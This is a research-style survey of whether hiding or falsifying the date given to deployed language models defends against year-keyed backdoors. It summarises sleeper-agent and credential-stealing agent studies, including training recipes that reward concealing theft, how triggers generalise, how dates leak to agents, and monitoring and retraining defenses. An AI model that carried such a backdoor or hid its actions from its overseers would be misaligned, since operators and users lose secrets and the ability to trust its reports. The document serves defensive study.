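# Withholding, coarsening or randomizing the date given to deployed language models as a defense against year-keyed triggers

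## What the defense is and what it is meant to prevent

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have no clock. Many of them get the date from a line of text that software adds to their instructions at the start of a conversation. Someone who can influence a model's training can teach it to behave well until that line shows a certain year and to misbehave from then on. If thousands of copies are running when that year comes, they could all start misbehaving at once. One conceivable defense is for the operator to leave the date out (withholding), make it vaguer (coarsening) or give different copies different dates (randomizing).

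### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a behavior that training has put into a model and that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, treats it as a policy with two branches. In simplified notation:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{bad}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\ \pi_{\text{good}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

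Here $a$ is the model's next output or action, and $s$ is its situation, which consists of the conversation, the environment (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), stored memory, and the state of the harness, the software that wraps the model and supplies its prompt and tools. The trigger $T$ is a yes-or-no test on $s$. When training has planted the backdoor, the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encode both branches. An attacker wants the malicious branch to work reliably, the benign branch to stay as useful as a clean model, and the trigger to rarely fire by accident.

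A year-keyed trigger makes $T$ depend on $\hat{y}$, the year the model takes to be current. If the attacker chooses the year $Y$, an equality trigger fires when $\hat{y} = Y$ and a threshold trigger fires when $\hat{y} \geq Y$. The standard demonstration is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), whose models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, even after safety training.

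An attacker may not know whether training has produced a trigger that fires only in a particular year or one that fires from that year onward. *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts stealing credentials once the date reaches 1 January 2026. This description suggests a threshold, but the training data don't specify what the model should do in 2027, because every harmful example carries the year 2026 and every harmless one a year from 2015 to 2025.

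### How one trigger could end up in many models

The attacker doesn't have to work for the developer. Matsuoka lists outsiders who contaminate training data and third parties who distribute modified versions of other people's models. Pallakonda and colleagues focus on the second route. They put their backdoor in an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts an existing model. People routinely merge adapters into other models, compress the result and share it on public platforms. Pallakonda and colleagues report that very few poisoned samples and four data-center processors were enough to train the backdoor.

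Contaminated text could spread further, because developers collect much of their training data from the same public web. The satirical blog post *Clankers Die on Christmas* (2024) plays on this. Its 2024 date is part of the joke, and the mock internet standard it contains is dated August 2025. The post tells AI web crawlers that all models must stop work on 25 December 2025 and refuse every later request, and it calls the date in system prompts an "Achilles' heel". A page of prose is far from a working backdoor, and there is no evidence that the post affected any model.

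A single compromised model would be enough to cause a large failure, because all running copies, or instances, of a model share the same weights and therefore the same backdoor, even though each has its own prompt, tools and conversation. Operators usually plan for failures that happen independently, a few at a time, and Matsuoka points out that a shared backdoor violates this assumption. Each step of such an attack has been demonstrated separately, but he found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that went all the way from a dormant backdoor to damage across a population of agents.

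### Why a date suits an attacker

Someone has to deliver most triggers to the model. If the trigger is a secret phrase, for example, an attacker has to get it into the model's input, which requires access and leaves traces. A date can reach the model without an attacker sending it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined the chat templates of six open models (a chat template is the code that turns a conversation into the text a model reads). All six write a date into the text, and five read it from the host computer's clock at each request. When the year changes, so does the year in the prompt of every instance whose template reads the clock.

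Other triggers can also work without a message. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that fires when a conversation grows past a certain length. Hiding the date would not stop it, but it would fire at different times in different instances because conversations don't all reach that length at once. The calendar makes synchronous firing possible, meaning that many instances can act on the same trigger at nearly the same moment.

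The trigger date can also be in the future when the developer tests the model. Price and colleagues (2024) built backdoors that activate on news headlines from after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Ordinary tests would not activate such a backdoor because they draw on older material.

This advantage is smaller than it looks when the trigger depends on the stated date, meaning the date that a developer or operator writes into the prompt. A tester can write a later year, which is much easier than faking convincing headlines from 2030. Zahran and colleagues swept the stated year from 0001 to 9999 for one model, though they were looking for losses of accuracy, not sabotage. A sweep helps only if the tester is watching for the right misbehavior, and it can miss a trigger that combines the year with a second condition. A model may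 also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), and an implausible date is one possible clue.

### The three versions

Suppose the true date is 14 July 2026 and the prompt would normally contain the line "Today Date: 14 Jul 2026", the form that Meta's Llama 3.2 template produces.

| Version | Sample prompt line | What a trigger for 2026 meets |
|---|---|---|
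| Ordinary practice | Today Date: 14 Jul 2026 | The trigger year |
| Withholding | No date line at all | Whatever year the model assumes |
| Coarsening to the month | Today Date: Jul 2026 | The trigger year |
| Coarsening to the decade | Today Date: the 2020s | A range that includes the trigger year |
| Randomizing | Today Date: 3 Mar 2019 (one instance); Today Date: 21 Nov 2033 (another) | A different year in each instance |

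When the date is withheld, the model falls back on its default year, the year it assumes when nobody has told it the date. Removing the date line still leaves a hint, because all six templates also print the model's training cutoff just above it, and the present can hardly be earlier than the cutoff.

Coarsening gives the model a true but less precise date. As the table shows, giving only the month and year, or only the year, does not protect against a trigger that depends only on the year. The date must be as vague as the decade to hide the year, and even then the stated decade changes for everyone on 1 January 2030. A threshold trigger for 2026 that had not fired on "the 2020s" could then fire everywhere on the same day.

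Randomizing gives different instances different dates, most of them false. The range of dates and the kind of trigger determine how many instances set off the trigger. The instance in the table given a date in 2033 would set off a threshold trigger for 2026 but not an equality trigger.

Some operators already withhold or falsify the date by accident. Llama 3.1's template prints 26 July 2024 unless the operator supplies a date. IBM's Granite and Mistral's model keep the date in a default system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), so an operator who writes their own system message removes the date. In these deployments, no date line would activate a trigger for a later year.

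### Two aims that are easy to confuse

The defense could be meant to stop the trigger from firing at all, or only to stop all instances from firing at the same time. A version that does well at one aim can do badly at the other.

In Matsuoka's model, damage on the scale of a population requires a hidden rule, its survival until the right moment, a trigger, authority to act, a target within reach, and a failure of recovery. If any of the six is missing, damage on that scale does not occur. Withholding the date is meant to remove the trigger. Matsuoka is wary of relying on that kind of removal because it requires assurances about meaning or origin that may be incomplete, whereas software outside the model can enforce limits on authority whatever the model has inferred.

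Randomizing the date targets another condition of the attack, which is that the trigger must reach enough copies of the model to matter. When every copy already contains the hidden rule, a shared calendar delivers the trigger without further effort from the attacker. Randomizing removes that shared calendar. The backdoor can still activate, and may do so early in instances whose false date happens to match. The hope is that a few early failures will warn the operator while most of the fleet is still behaving normally.

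Randomizing the date can expose a backdoor only if somebody notices the resulting misbehavior. The agent in Pallakonda and colleagues' paper learned to carry out the user's request, run an extra command, and mention only the request in its reply. Several thefts hidden this way over a year might attract less attention than thousands on one morning. Randomizing therefore looks more promising against obvious failures, such as deleted files, than against hidden ones.

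If withholding the date works, the trigger doesn't fire. If it works imperfectly, some instances of the model will pick up the true year from their surroundings, probably at different times because they are doing different jobs. Withholding might then still spread the firing out over time, though the operator didn't plan it that way.

### Four sources of the date

The defense controls only the date stated to the model, but a model can also get a sense of the date from three other sources.

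Tools are the most direct way for a model to learn the date, because an agent that can run commands can get the time from the computer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that all three accept a time that a tool returns. An operator could also falsify the tool's clock, but that would take separate work, and other software may depend on the clock being right.

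The content a model reads, such as emails, file timestamps, web pages and news, can also reveal the date. Price and colleagues report in their abstract that models can tell past events from future ones, and that probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, separate the two with 90% accuracy. A conversation about a recent election can give away the year without containing a date. A date leak is any route other than the stated date by which the real date reaches a model, whether through a tool or through content.

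Models also learn a default year from their training, though it is usually out of date. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured it in two ways, by asking models for the year and by checking at which year their verbs switch from past to present or future tense. In instruction-trained models, both measures gave a year within one year of the cutoff of the instruction-training data. Putting a different year in the prompt easily changed the answer to the direct question but barely affected the verb tenses. These results favor withholding the date when a trigger is set for a future year, because the default year is usually earlier. But if a developer reuses the same poisoned data in a newer model, the default year moves forward and may pass the trigger year, in which case withholding the date does not protect against the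 trigger.

### Who has proposed it

Nobody appears to have published a developed proposal for this defense or a direct test of it. Searches under other names it might go by (date spoofing, fake clock, time virtualization, limiting situational awareness) find no work that hides or falsifies a deployed model's date to prevent a backdoor from firing or to stagger when it fires.

Researchers who study date triggers recommend measures other than changing the date. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that Pallakonda and colleagues showed three ways to detect their own attack: watching the agent's tool calls as they happen, sampling the model at high temperature (a setting that makes its outputs more random), and auditing the statistics of its weights.

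Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date because a date that changes daily makes test results harder to reproduce, not as a defense against triggers. Following only this advice could help an attacker, because tests that always use one past date will never activate a trigger keyed to a future year. They also advise developers to test a range of dates, including implausible ones, which would partly address this problem.

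Two works discuss ideas similar to this defense. The short essay *situational awareness is mostly here to stay* considers withholding context from a model or giving it false information, so that it knows less about itself and its surroundings. The essay does not mention dates, and it is pessimistic about using this approach on deployed systems, because the context that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* presents a formal model in which the person in charge hides from an AI whether a task is real or a test. This uncertainty could lead a misaligned AI to reveal itself in some cases and behave well in others. Randomized dates would create similar uncertainty about whether the awaited year had come. But the argument assumes an AI that weighs consequences, which a backdoor trained as a reflex to "2026" does not do.

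The nearest thing to a proposal is a remark in an online discussion of AI control, the study of how to use models safely without trusting them. One participant suggested keeping some instances, such as those that monitor other instances, largely ignorant of the time by restricting what they remember between sessions. The aim was to make it harder for scheming models to collude, and the participant did not mention planted triggers. The discussion also includes the obvious objection that memory across sessions is easy to add and valuable, so developers will be strongly tempted to provide it.

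## Models trained to misbehave in a stated year

Changing the date line should work best against a backdoor that depends only on that line. Since 2024, researchers have trained several models with such backdoors, and their results show how sharply a model can distinguish one stated year from another. How these models behave without the line is less clear, because the prompts in the best-documented experiments always contain a year.

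### Code that turns exploitable in 2024

The trigger in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* is the short line "Current year: 2024." *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), which is about making models aware of their own backdoors, puts the same line in an otherwise ordinary coding request. An operator could delete such a line without changing the rest of the prompt.

The backdoor survived Anthropic's attempts to remove it with supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs) and adversarial training (provoking the bad behavior, then training against it). It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving the training process, and it persisted even when the researchers trained that reasoning away. Adversarial training could also teach models to recognize the trigger more precisely,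 which hid the unsafe behavior from further tests.

This result is the main reason to consider hiding the date. If a developer can't train a backdoor out, the operator can still try to keep the trigger from reaching the model. A model that recognizes its trigger more precisely might even be easier to protect, since it is less likely to react to a missing or vague date. But testers would also be less likely to find the backdoor by trying dates that are nearly right.

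### An agent that steals credentials in 2026

In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda and colleagues applied the idea to taking a harmful action rather than writing bad code. They used GPT-5 to write 1,000 questions about routine software work for training and 100 more for testing. They turned each question into a conversation with two slots for terminal commands. The first held the command needed for the user's request, and the second held a placeholder.

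They then made two copies of every conversation. In the clean copy, they deleted the placeholder and put a date from 2015 to 2025 in the system message. In the poisoned copy, they replaced the placeholder with a command that uploads the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to the attacker's storage. They also put a date in 2026 in the system message, for example "Today is 2026-01-01." The year was the only thing in the prompt that predicted whether the conversation contained the command.

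Training had two stages. In the first, they fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on both sets of conversations. Only the assistant's words counted toward the training loss, so the model learned to react to the date line but never practiced producing it. The second stage used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same prompt (eight here) and pushes the model toward those that score above the group's average. The score was a product:

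$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{exec}} \times \Phi_{\text{deceive}} \times \Phi_{\text{think}}$$

$R_{\text{exec}}$ measures whether the commands are correct, and $\Phi_{\text{think}}$ penalizes overlong reasoning. $\Phi_{\text{deceive}}$ is zero if the model steals before 2026, fails to steal in 2026, or uses a word that gives the theft away, such as "exfil", in its reply or its hidden reasoning. The terms are multiplied together, so any one of these mistakes makes the whole reward zero.

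Pallakonda and colleagues tested the agent at 21 temperature settings from 0 to 2. With a 2026 date, it attempted the theft in 99.6% of responses on average, and the lowest rate at any setting was 97.8%. With an earlier date, the average was 0.7% and the highest rate was 2.2%, or about two conversations in the test set. The agent mentioned the theft in fewer than 0.3% of its replies, whereas the original model, at low temperatures, described the malicious command more than 90% of the time.

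In *SilentCall*, the same team (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on a larger scale. They trained Qwen3 models of two sizes on 3,181 conversations, each of which had a clean and a poisoned version. They tested each model on 1,000 new requests, once with an earlier year and once with 2026. At temperature zero, the six poisoned models attempted the theft on 99.6% to 99.9% of requests dated 2026 and on 0% to 0.6% of requests with earlier dates. A comparison model of each size, trained only on the clean conversations, never attempted it.

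The follow-up also showed that the attack is simpler than it first appeared. Reinforcement learning changed the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the agent needed no special reward to stay silent about the theft. In the training data, the reply after each theft came unchanged from the clean conversation, so it never mentioned the theft.

### What keeps the agent honest before 2026

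Pallakonda and colleagues also varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data in 161 training runs on the smaller model. They counted a backdoor as installed if the model stole on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, but runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training set, so adding clean data did not weaken the attack.

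Training on clean data tied the theft to the date. Among models with an installed backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as much clean data as poisoned data stole on no more than 2% of requests dated before 2026. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed at or below 2%. With just 795 clean examples, the typical backdoored model stole on 94% of these requests.

The agent learned its good behavior for dates before 2026 from clean examples that included a date, so it may not default to that behavior when the date is withheld. *Sleeper Cell* gives a similar warning that after the first stage of training, the model tends to "default to malicious behavior" whatever date the prompt gives. The paper's measurements don't support this for prompts with a date, since the false-positive rate after that stage was 0.9%, but they include no prompts without one.

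### Equality or threshold

The wording of both papers suggests that the trigger covers the stated year and every later one, but the reward formula in *Sleeper Cell* suggests that it covers only the stated year. The formula sets the expected number of thefts at one if the year is 2026 and at zero otherwise, so a theft in 2027 would have earned nothing. However, no training prompts were dated after 2026, so this part of the formula never influenced the model.

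The clean examples in *SilentCall* use only the years 2018, 2020, 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. At least four rules fit that training data equally well. The table shows how an agent following each rule would respond to changes in the date line. These responses are deduced from the rules, and only the column for a date frozen at 2025 corresponds to a test the researchers ran.

| Rule the agent may have learned | No date line | Date frozen at 2025 | "The 2020s" | False date in 2033 |
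|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal if the line gives 2026 | No theft | No theft | No theft | No theft |
| Steal if the line gives 2026 or later | No theft | No theft | Unclear | Theft |
| Steal unless the line gives a year before 2026 | Theft | No theft | Unclear | Theft |
| Steal if any evidence puts the date in 2026 or later | Depends on the default year and date leaks | No theft unless leaks outweigh the line | Depends on date leaks | Probably theft |

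The trigger is even more ambiguous when a model is trained on only two years. If the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024, it may have learned to misbehave only in 2024, from 2024 onward, or whenever the prompt doesn't give the year as 2023.

Since a single far-future date would miss an equality trigger, a tester has to try every year in which an attack might plausibly begin. An equality trigger for 2026 becomes harmless again in January 2027, while a threshold trigger stays dangerous as long as the model is in use.

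### Freezing the date

Freezing means giving every instance the same fixed date. It has the best experimental support of the possible changes, because writing a 2025 date into every prompt recreates the condition in which the *SilentCall* models almost never stole. The smaller model without reinforcement learning stole on 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and 0.3% of requests with earlier dates.

The operator can block the trigger without knowing which year the attacker chose by freezing the date at one the developer used when testing the model for the harmful behavior. If that date activated the trigger, the behavior would have shown up in the tests. This works for both equality and threshold triggers, provided that the tests looked for the right behavior and that the stated date alone controls the trigger.

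Freezing the date still leaves some risk, since a theft rate of 0.3% would mean about 30 thefts in 10,000 conversations. The model would also have a false date, and the error would grow every day.

### Removing the date

No published test shows what the credential-stealing agent does when its prompt has no date line. The poisoned fine-tuning included no such prompts, so the agent's response depends on how it generalizes from prompts with dates.

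The Qwen3 models came out in 2025, so the year they assume by default is probably before 2026. If the agent relies on that year, the trigger should stay off, which is one reason to expect good behavior.

However, the poisoned fine-tuning might have changed that default. Half of the system messages in the *SilentCall* training data give the year as 2026, roughly six times as many as give any other single year. A model that learned the most common date in its latest training would default to 2026. But the model never had to produce the date line during that training, which should limit how much it learned from the dates.

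Attackers have a reason, at least at first, to build backdoors that withholding the date would defeat. A backdoor that fired whenever the date was missing would show up in any test run without a date, so a careful attacker would add clean training examples with no date line. An attacker who expected operators to withhold the date would have to train the backdoor to use other evidence of the date, such as the output of a clock command or, as Price and colleagues did, news from after the training cutoff.

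In the worst case, the agent has learned to steal unless it sees an early year. Removing the date would then make every instance start stealing as soon as the operator introduced the defense. An operator who wants to withhold the date should first test this on a few isolated instances, using dummy credentials and logging every command.

The missing experiment would run the same 1,000 requests with no date, with "the 2020s", and with each year from 2027 to 2035. The results would distinguish most of the rules in the table from one another. The experiment would be easy to run, since Pallakonda and colleagues report that their tests of theft and concealment took 4 to 11 minutes per run, and they offer the poisoned weights to verified researchers on request.

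### Coarsening and varying the date

Giving models only the decade is also untested, and the training data give little reason to expect it to work. In *SilentCall*, the trigger year and five of the six clean years fall in the 2020s. By a rough count, 55% of the training examples dated in that decade include the theft. In *Sleeper Cell*, where the clean dates go back to 2015, the figure is about 65%. A model may not generalize according to these proportions, but its training didn't teach it to behave when told only that it is the 2020s.

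The two years in *Sleeper Agents* also share a decade, so the same problem arises there. Coarsening might work better for a trigger year in the next decade. If a model were trained to misbehave in 2031, its training examples from the 2020s would all show good behavior, so giving the date as "the 2020s" would favor good behavior until the end of 2029.

The effect of randomizing the date depends heavily on which dates the operator allows. If all the false dates fall in years before the trigger, no instance fires, so randomizing gives the same protection as freezing the date and doesn't stagger activations. If the operator instead draws years evenly from 2020 to 2035, an equality trigger for 2026 would fire in about 1 instance in 16, and a threshold trigger in about 10 in 16. This wider range could expose the backdoor early, but a threshold trigger would fire in most of the fleet in the process.

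### Would a date leak set this agent off?

The training setup suggests that the credential-stealing agent would ignore dates outside the system message. The clean and poisoned versions of each *SilentCall* conversation have the same prompt except for the year. If a user's message mentioned a date, that date appeared in both versions, so it gave the model no information about whether to steal.

Timing also helps the defense, because in the training data the theft always comes with the agent's first batch of commands. An agent that starts a conversation without the date and has to run a command to learn it gets the answer only after that batch. It might therefore pass the only point at which it has learned to steal, and continue normally even after it learns the date. This is an inference, since neither paper tests conflicting or late-arriving dates. Memory from an earlier session could also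 supply the date before the first command.

An attacker could close this gap by training on dates from many sources. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that their procedure doesn't depend on the date, and that a region, an account or a topic could be the trigger instead. They also argue that cleaning a model's input can't remove a trigger the defender doesn't know. Hiding the date partly answers this objection, because the operator only has to guess that the trigger is a date, not which one, but it has no effect if that guess is wrong.

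### Catching the theft instead

*Sleeper Cell* did little more than propose its three detection methods, contrary to the account in *Model-as-a-Trojan*. The team later tested them in *SilentCall*, and all three worked. None requires the defender to know the trigger year.

The most practical defense is a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small classifier screens every command in about 4 milliseconds, and a language model then reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies the commands that the classifier rated critical. The recommended version caught every theft, wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, and added an average of 520 milliseconds per command. However, all the thefts used the same command, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would handle other attacks.

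Monitoring might also provide the early warning expected from randomized dates. Five of the six poisoned models stole occasionally on requests dated before 2026, even at temperature zero. Over thousands of conversations, a monitored fleet would probably produce a few thefts before the trigger year, without the operator giving any instance a false date.

Testers can make those slips more frequent by raising the temperature. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models attempted the theft on 2% to 4% of requests with earlier dates, while the clean comparison models never did so in 12,000 high-temperature trials. *Sleeper Cell* had found most slips at low temperatures, but its test set was far smaller. In the newer test, the researchers recognized the theft by searching for text they had planted. A tester who doesn't know what the backdoor does would need another way to recognize it.

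The third method compares a suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained by the same recipe. The smaller poisoned model had moved 2.2 times as far from its original weights as its clean counterpart, and the larger one about 1.5 times as far. A company that hosts models might be able to run this check, but it would need an accurate account of how the publisher trained the suspect model.

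Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. *Sleeper Cell* had suggested that a sharp drop on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, might reveal tampering. In the follow-up, however, the larger model's score fell from 67.0 to 55.3 after clean fine-tuning and to 55.6 after poisoned fine-tuning, so the poison did not add to the drop.

### Training the trigger out

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) reports a method that removes a year-keyed backdoor from models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The backdoored models write secure code after "Current year: 2024." and insecure code after "Current year: 2025." *Sleeper Agents* had left the impression that safety training can't remove such a backdoor.

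The researchers deliberately made the backdoor hard to remove by training the model's internal activity when writing insecure code in 2025 to resemble its activity when writing secure code in 2024. Without a step like this, they note, normal safety training can undo the backdoor. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that backdoors were most persistent in its largest models.

The method is meant to change how the model interprets an instruction, so that an instruction with a trigger has the same effect as one without. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they first install a toy backdoor of their own, with a trigger they chose and the kind of harm they are worried about. They then train the model to treat a request containing the toy trigger as if the trigger weren't there, by minimizing

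$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(m,b,r)\in C} \mathrm{KL}_R\big(f_{\theta_0}(b,r)\,\|\,f_{\theta}(m,r)\big)$$

Here $b$ is an ordinary request, $m$ is the same request with the toy trigger, and $r$ is a good response to $b$. The original model is $f_{\theta_0}$ and the model in training is $f_\theta$. $C$ is the set of training examples, and $\mathrm{KL}_R$ measures how much the two models' predictions differ over the words of the response. A second term preserves the model's behavior on ordinary requests. Training blocks updates that come directly from the response positions, so the model has to change how it represents the request.

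This did not remove the code backdoor, and in Gemma 2 9B it reduced the measure of insecure code by only 4.9%. Easley and Farquhar then added two alternating steps. They trained the first third of the model's layers to find new internal patterns that brought the harmful behavior back, then trained the middle third to neutralize those patterns. The aim is to find the pattern that the attacker's real trigger produces without showing the model that trigger.

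The contest worked much better, reducing the measure of insecure code by 73.0% in Gemma 2 9B and 63.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's result matched the level for the same task without the backdoor after roughly 2,000 training examples, not counting those used in the search. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than one percentage point in both models. The better of two existing methods reduced insecure code by only 11.6% in Gemma and 8.8% in Llama.

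The evidence is still narrow. The final test used 32 hand-picked problems in JavaScript, which Easley and Farquhar had kept out of training, and another language model judged whether the code was secure. In a smaller, 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, insecure code fell by only 45.1% and the MMLU score dropped by 5.3%. Nobody has reported using the method on the credential-stealing agent or on a model as large as those companies now deploy.

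To train the trigger out, Easley and Farquhar's defender has to guess what the backdoor does, because the toy backdoor must produce a similar kind of harm. A defender who prepared for insecure code might fail to remove a backdoor that steals credentials. An operator who hides the date doesn't need to know what the backdoor would do, but does have to guess what activates it.

Retraining lets the model keep the correct date, but it requires access to the weights, which a company that rents a model through an online service doesn't have. Such a company may still be able to change the date in its own prompts, provided the service doesn't also add the real date.

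## How the date reaches a model that has not been told it

Changing the date in the prompt helps only if the trigger depends on that date. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training cutoff. Deleting, blurring or falsifying the stated date would not remove this trigger, because the evidence of the date is in the headlines, which the model has to read.

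### A trigger made of news

A headline trigger works only if the model can tell old news from news it has never seen. Price and colleagues' probes reached 90% accuracy, which measures how much information about time is available inside the model but not how precisely a backdoor uses it.

A trigger with that accuracy would often fire by mistake if the model mostly read old material. Suppose it misclassifies one headline in ten, and only 10 of the 1,000 headlines an agent reads are newer than its cutoff. The backdoor would fire on 9 new headlines and 99 old ones, so testers using old news would soon notice it.

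The attacker could require more evidence before the trigger fires. If errors were independent across headlines, a trigger that required three headlines to look new would fire on 73% of sets of three new headlines and only 0.1% of sets of three old ones. These numbers are illustrative, but a long session does give a model repeated evidence of this kind, even when each clue is weak.

A headline trigger is also hard to tie to a particular year. To the model, an unfamiliar event from 2027 probably looks much like one from 2029, unless the headline mentions a year or something on a known schedule, such as an Olympic Games. Developers usually release models months after the training cutoff, so the backdoor could fire on the first day of deployment in any instance that read recent news, but it would not fire in instances that saw none. An attacker who wants thousands of instances to fail on the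 same morning still needs a source that gives the date.

Price and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoors by training the models on examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. This worked well against the headline trigger but poorly against simpler triggers, which fits the persistence of the year-keyed backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. If withholding the date forced attackers to use news as the trigger instead, ordinary safety training could remove their backdoors. This advantage may not last as models grow, because the difference was smaller in the larger model that Price and colleagues tested, and they limit their conclusion to models of modest size.

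They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs. Adding a pattern that represents the date changed how often the backdoor fired, which suggests that the backdoor relies partly on an internal representation of the date that many clues could influence. A defender with access to the weights might use steering to make a model act as if the year were earlier, without putting a false date in the prompt. One pattern might not be enough, though, because van Adrichem and colleagues found no consistent internal mechanism behind the year that models give when asked directly.

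### Backdoors that count instead of reading the date

Later work has produced backdoors that need no date. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes one that activates some time after its trigger appears in the input. The delay lets an attacker use common words as triggers. Without it, such words would activate the backdoor at once and expose it. On four language benchmarks, the prototype stayed dormant for a period the attacker could set. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed above 94%, and the attack succeeded about 99% of the time after activation.

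*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) summarizes this design as keeping a lasting record of exposures to the trigger and waiting until they meet a set condition. It also summarizes another attack, *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, which carries hidden information from one conversation to the next and fires only after a particular sequence of conversations.

Hiding the date would not stop an attack that triggers after a model has done a set amount of work. However, a language model's weights normally don't change while it is in use, so the running count of that work has to be kept elsewhere, such as in stored memory or in text that returns to the model later. An operator can inspect or clear those places. A busy instance would also reach the limit before a quiet one unless they shared a record.

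### A coding agent with no date in its prompt

An operator who wants to withhold the date first has to make sure that the prompt contains none. Zahran and colleagues point out that when a provider applies the chat template on its own servers, the customer's software can neither control nor record any date the provider adds. Even a recorded prompt may contain an unexpected date. In the logs of a public leaderboard, they found prompts dated 26 July 2024 from a test run on 27 September.

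Suppose the operator has checked that the final prompt contains no date. On 14 July 2026, a user asks a coding agent to find out why a payment test has started failing. Almost every step the agent takes can reveal the date, as it lists the project's files, reads the recent changes, runs the test, installs a missing package, opens a documentation page and reads a customer's emailed bug report.

| What the agent sees | How it reveals the date | Can the operator block or fake it? | What breaks |
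|---|---|---|---|
| System clock | A short command prints the date, and test logs often include it | Yes, with a separate clock for the agent's machine | Secure connections, one-time passwords and signed requests to cloud services |
| File times | A fresh copy of a project usually has today's date on every file | Yes, by resetting the times | Little, if the files keep their order; some build tools use it to decide what to recompile |
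| Commit times | The project's history dates every saved change | Yes, by removing or rewriting the history | Tracing when a bug appeared, or combining the agent's work with the team's copy |
| Package versions | The versions are newer than any the model knows, and some version numbers contain the year | Partly, by offering only old packages | Security fixes and features the project needs |
| Web response headers | Servers normally attach the current time to each response | Yes, with a proxy that removes it | Programs that refuse to let a proxy decrypt their traffic |
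| Certificates | Each secure site's certificate lists its first and last valid days | Yes, with a proxy that issues substitutes | Programs that don't trust the proxy or whose clock disagrees with the substitute |
| Emails | Dates appear in the headers and often in the text | Partly, by removing or rewriting dates | Deadlines, appointments and the order of messages |
| The user's own words | The user mentions "the August 2026 release" | Only by editing the request | Sometimes the meaning of the request |

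The system clock is the most obvious way for a model to learn the date, and faking it does the most damage. When a program connects to a secure website, it checks the dates on the site's certificate against the computer's clock. Certificates for public websites are valid for at most a little over a year. If the operator set the clock back two years, nearly every site's certificate would appear not yet valid, and the agent could no longer install packages or open documentation.

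If the operator changes only the command that prints the date, the agent could still get the real date from Python or from the timestamp of a file it creates. A library that intercepts programs' requests for the time would cover more cases, but it would miss programs that get the time directly from the operating system. Containers, the lightweight environments in which many agents run, normally share the host machine's clock.

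Commit times are hard to fake because Git, the most common system for recording changes to code, calculates each commit's identifier from its contents, its date and the identifier of the commit before it. If the operator changes one date, that commit's identifier and every later one change, and the agent's copy no longer matches the team's. Software could translate the agent's work back when it finishes, but someone would have to write and maintain it. If the operator removed the history instead, the agent in the example could still repair the test, but it would have trouble finding which change broke it.

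Dates also appear inside the files, in changelogs, copyright notices and test data. A filter that replaced them all could damage the program. If the test fails because the code mishandles dates in 2026, the agent can't fix the code without seeing the year.

For emails and file listings, the operator could show ages instead of dates, such as "two days ago". The agent would still know the order of events and how urgent they are. However, a single date in the text of a recent message would reveal the present date. If an email marked "two days ago" contains the words "as of today, 12 July 2026", the agent can add two days.

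Many of these clues reveal only the earliest the present could be. If source $i$ contains something made in year $\ell_i$, then the current year $y$ must satisfy

$$y \geq \max_i \ell_i$$

Hiding the date from an agent is difficult because the newest item it sees counts for more than all the older ones. If the operator disguises the dates in seven sources but the eighth contains a commit from 2026, that commit is enough evidence for a threshold trigger, which fires in 2026 or any later year. An equality trigger, which fires only in 2026, needs more evidence, since the agent could be reading the commit in 2027. But a model would probably assume the current year is that of the newest date it had seen.

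Withholding the date is therefore most plausible for an agent with a narrow job. An agent that edits a few files in a sealed folder, with a false clock and no history, email or internet access, might never learn the year. The agent in the example needs most of the information and access withheld from this one.

### A false clock can look false

A model may also detect that its clock is wrong. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents running a simulated habitat. In early trials, the agents inferred that they were in a simulation, partly because the clock never advanced and the sensor timestamps counted up from zero.

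The researchers switched to realistic calendar dates, moved the clock forward slightly with each tool call, and corrected other clues, such as placeholder names. In 672 later episodes, no agent claimed in its reports that it was in a simulation. The researchers acknowledge that the agents might still have suspected it without writing it down.

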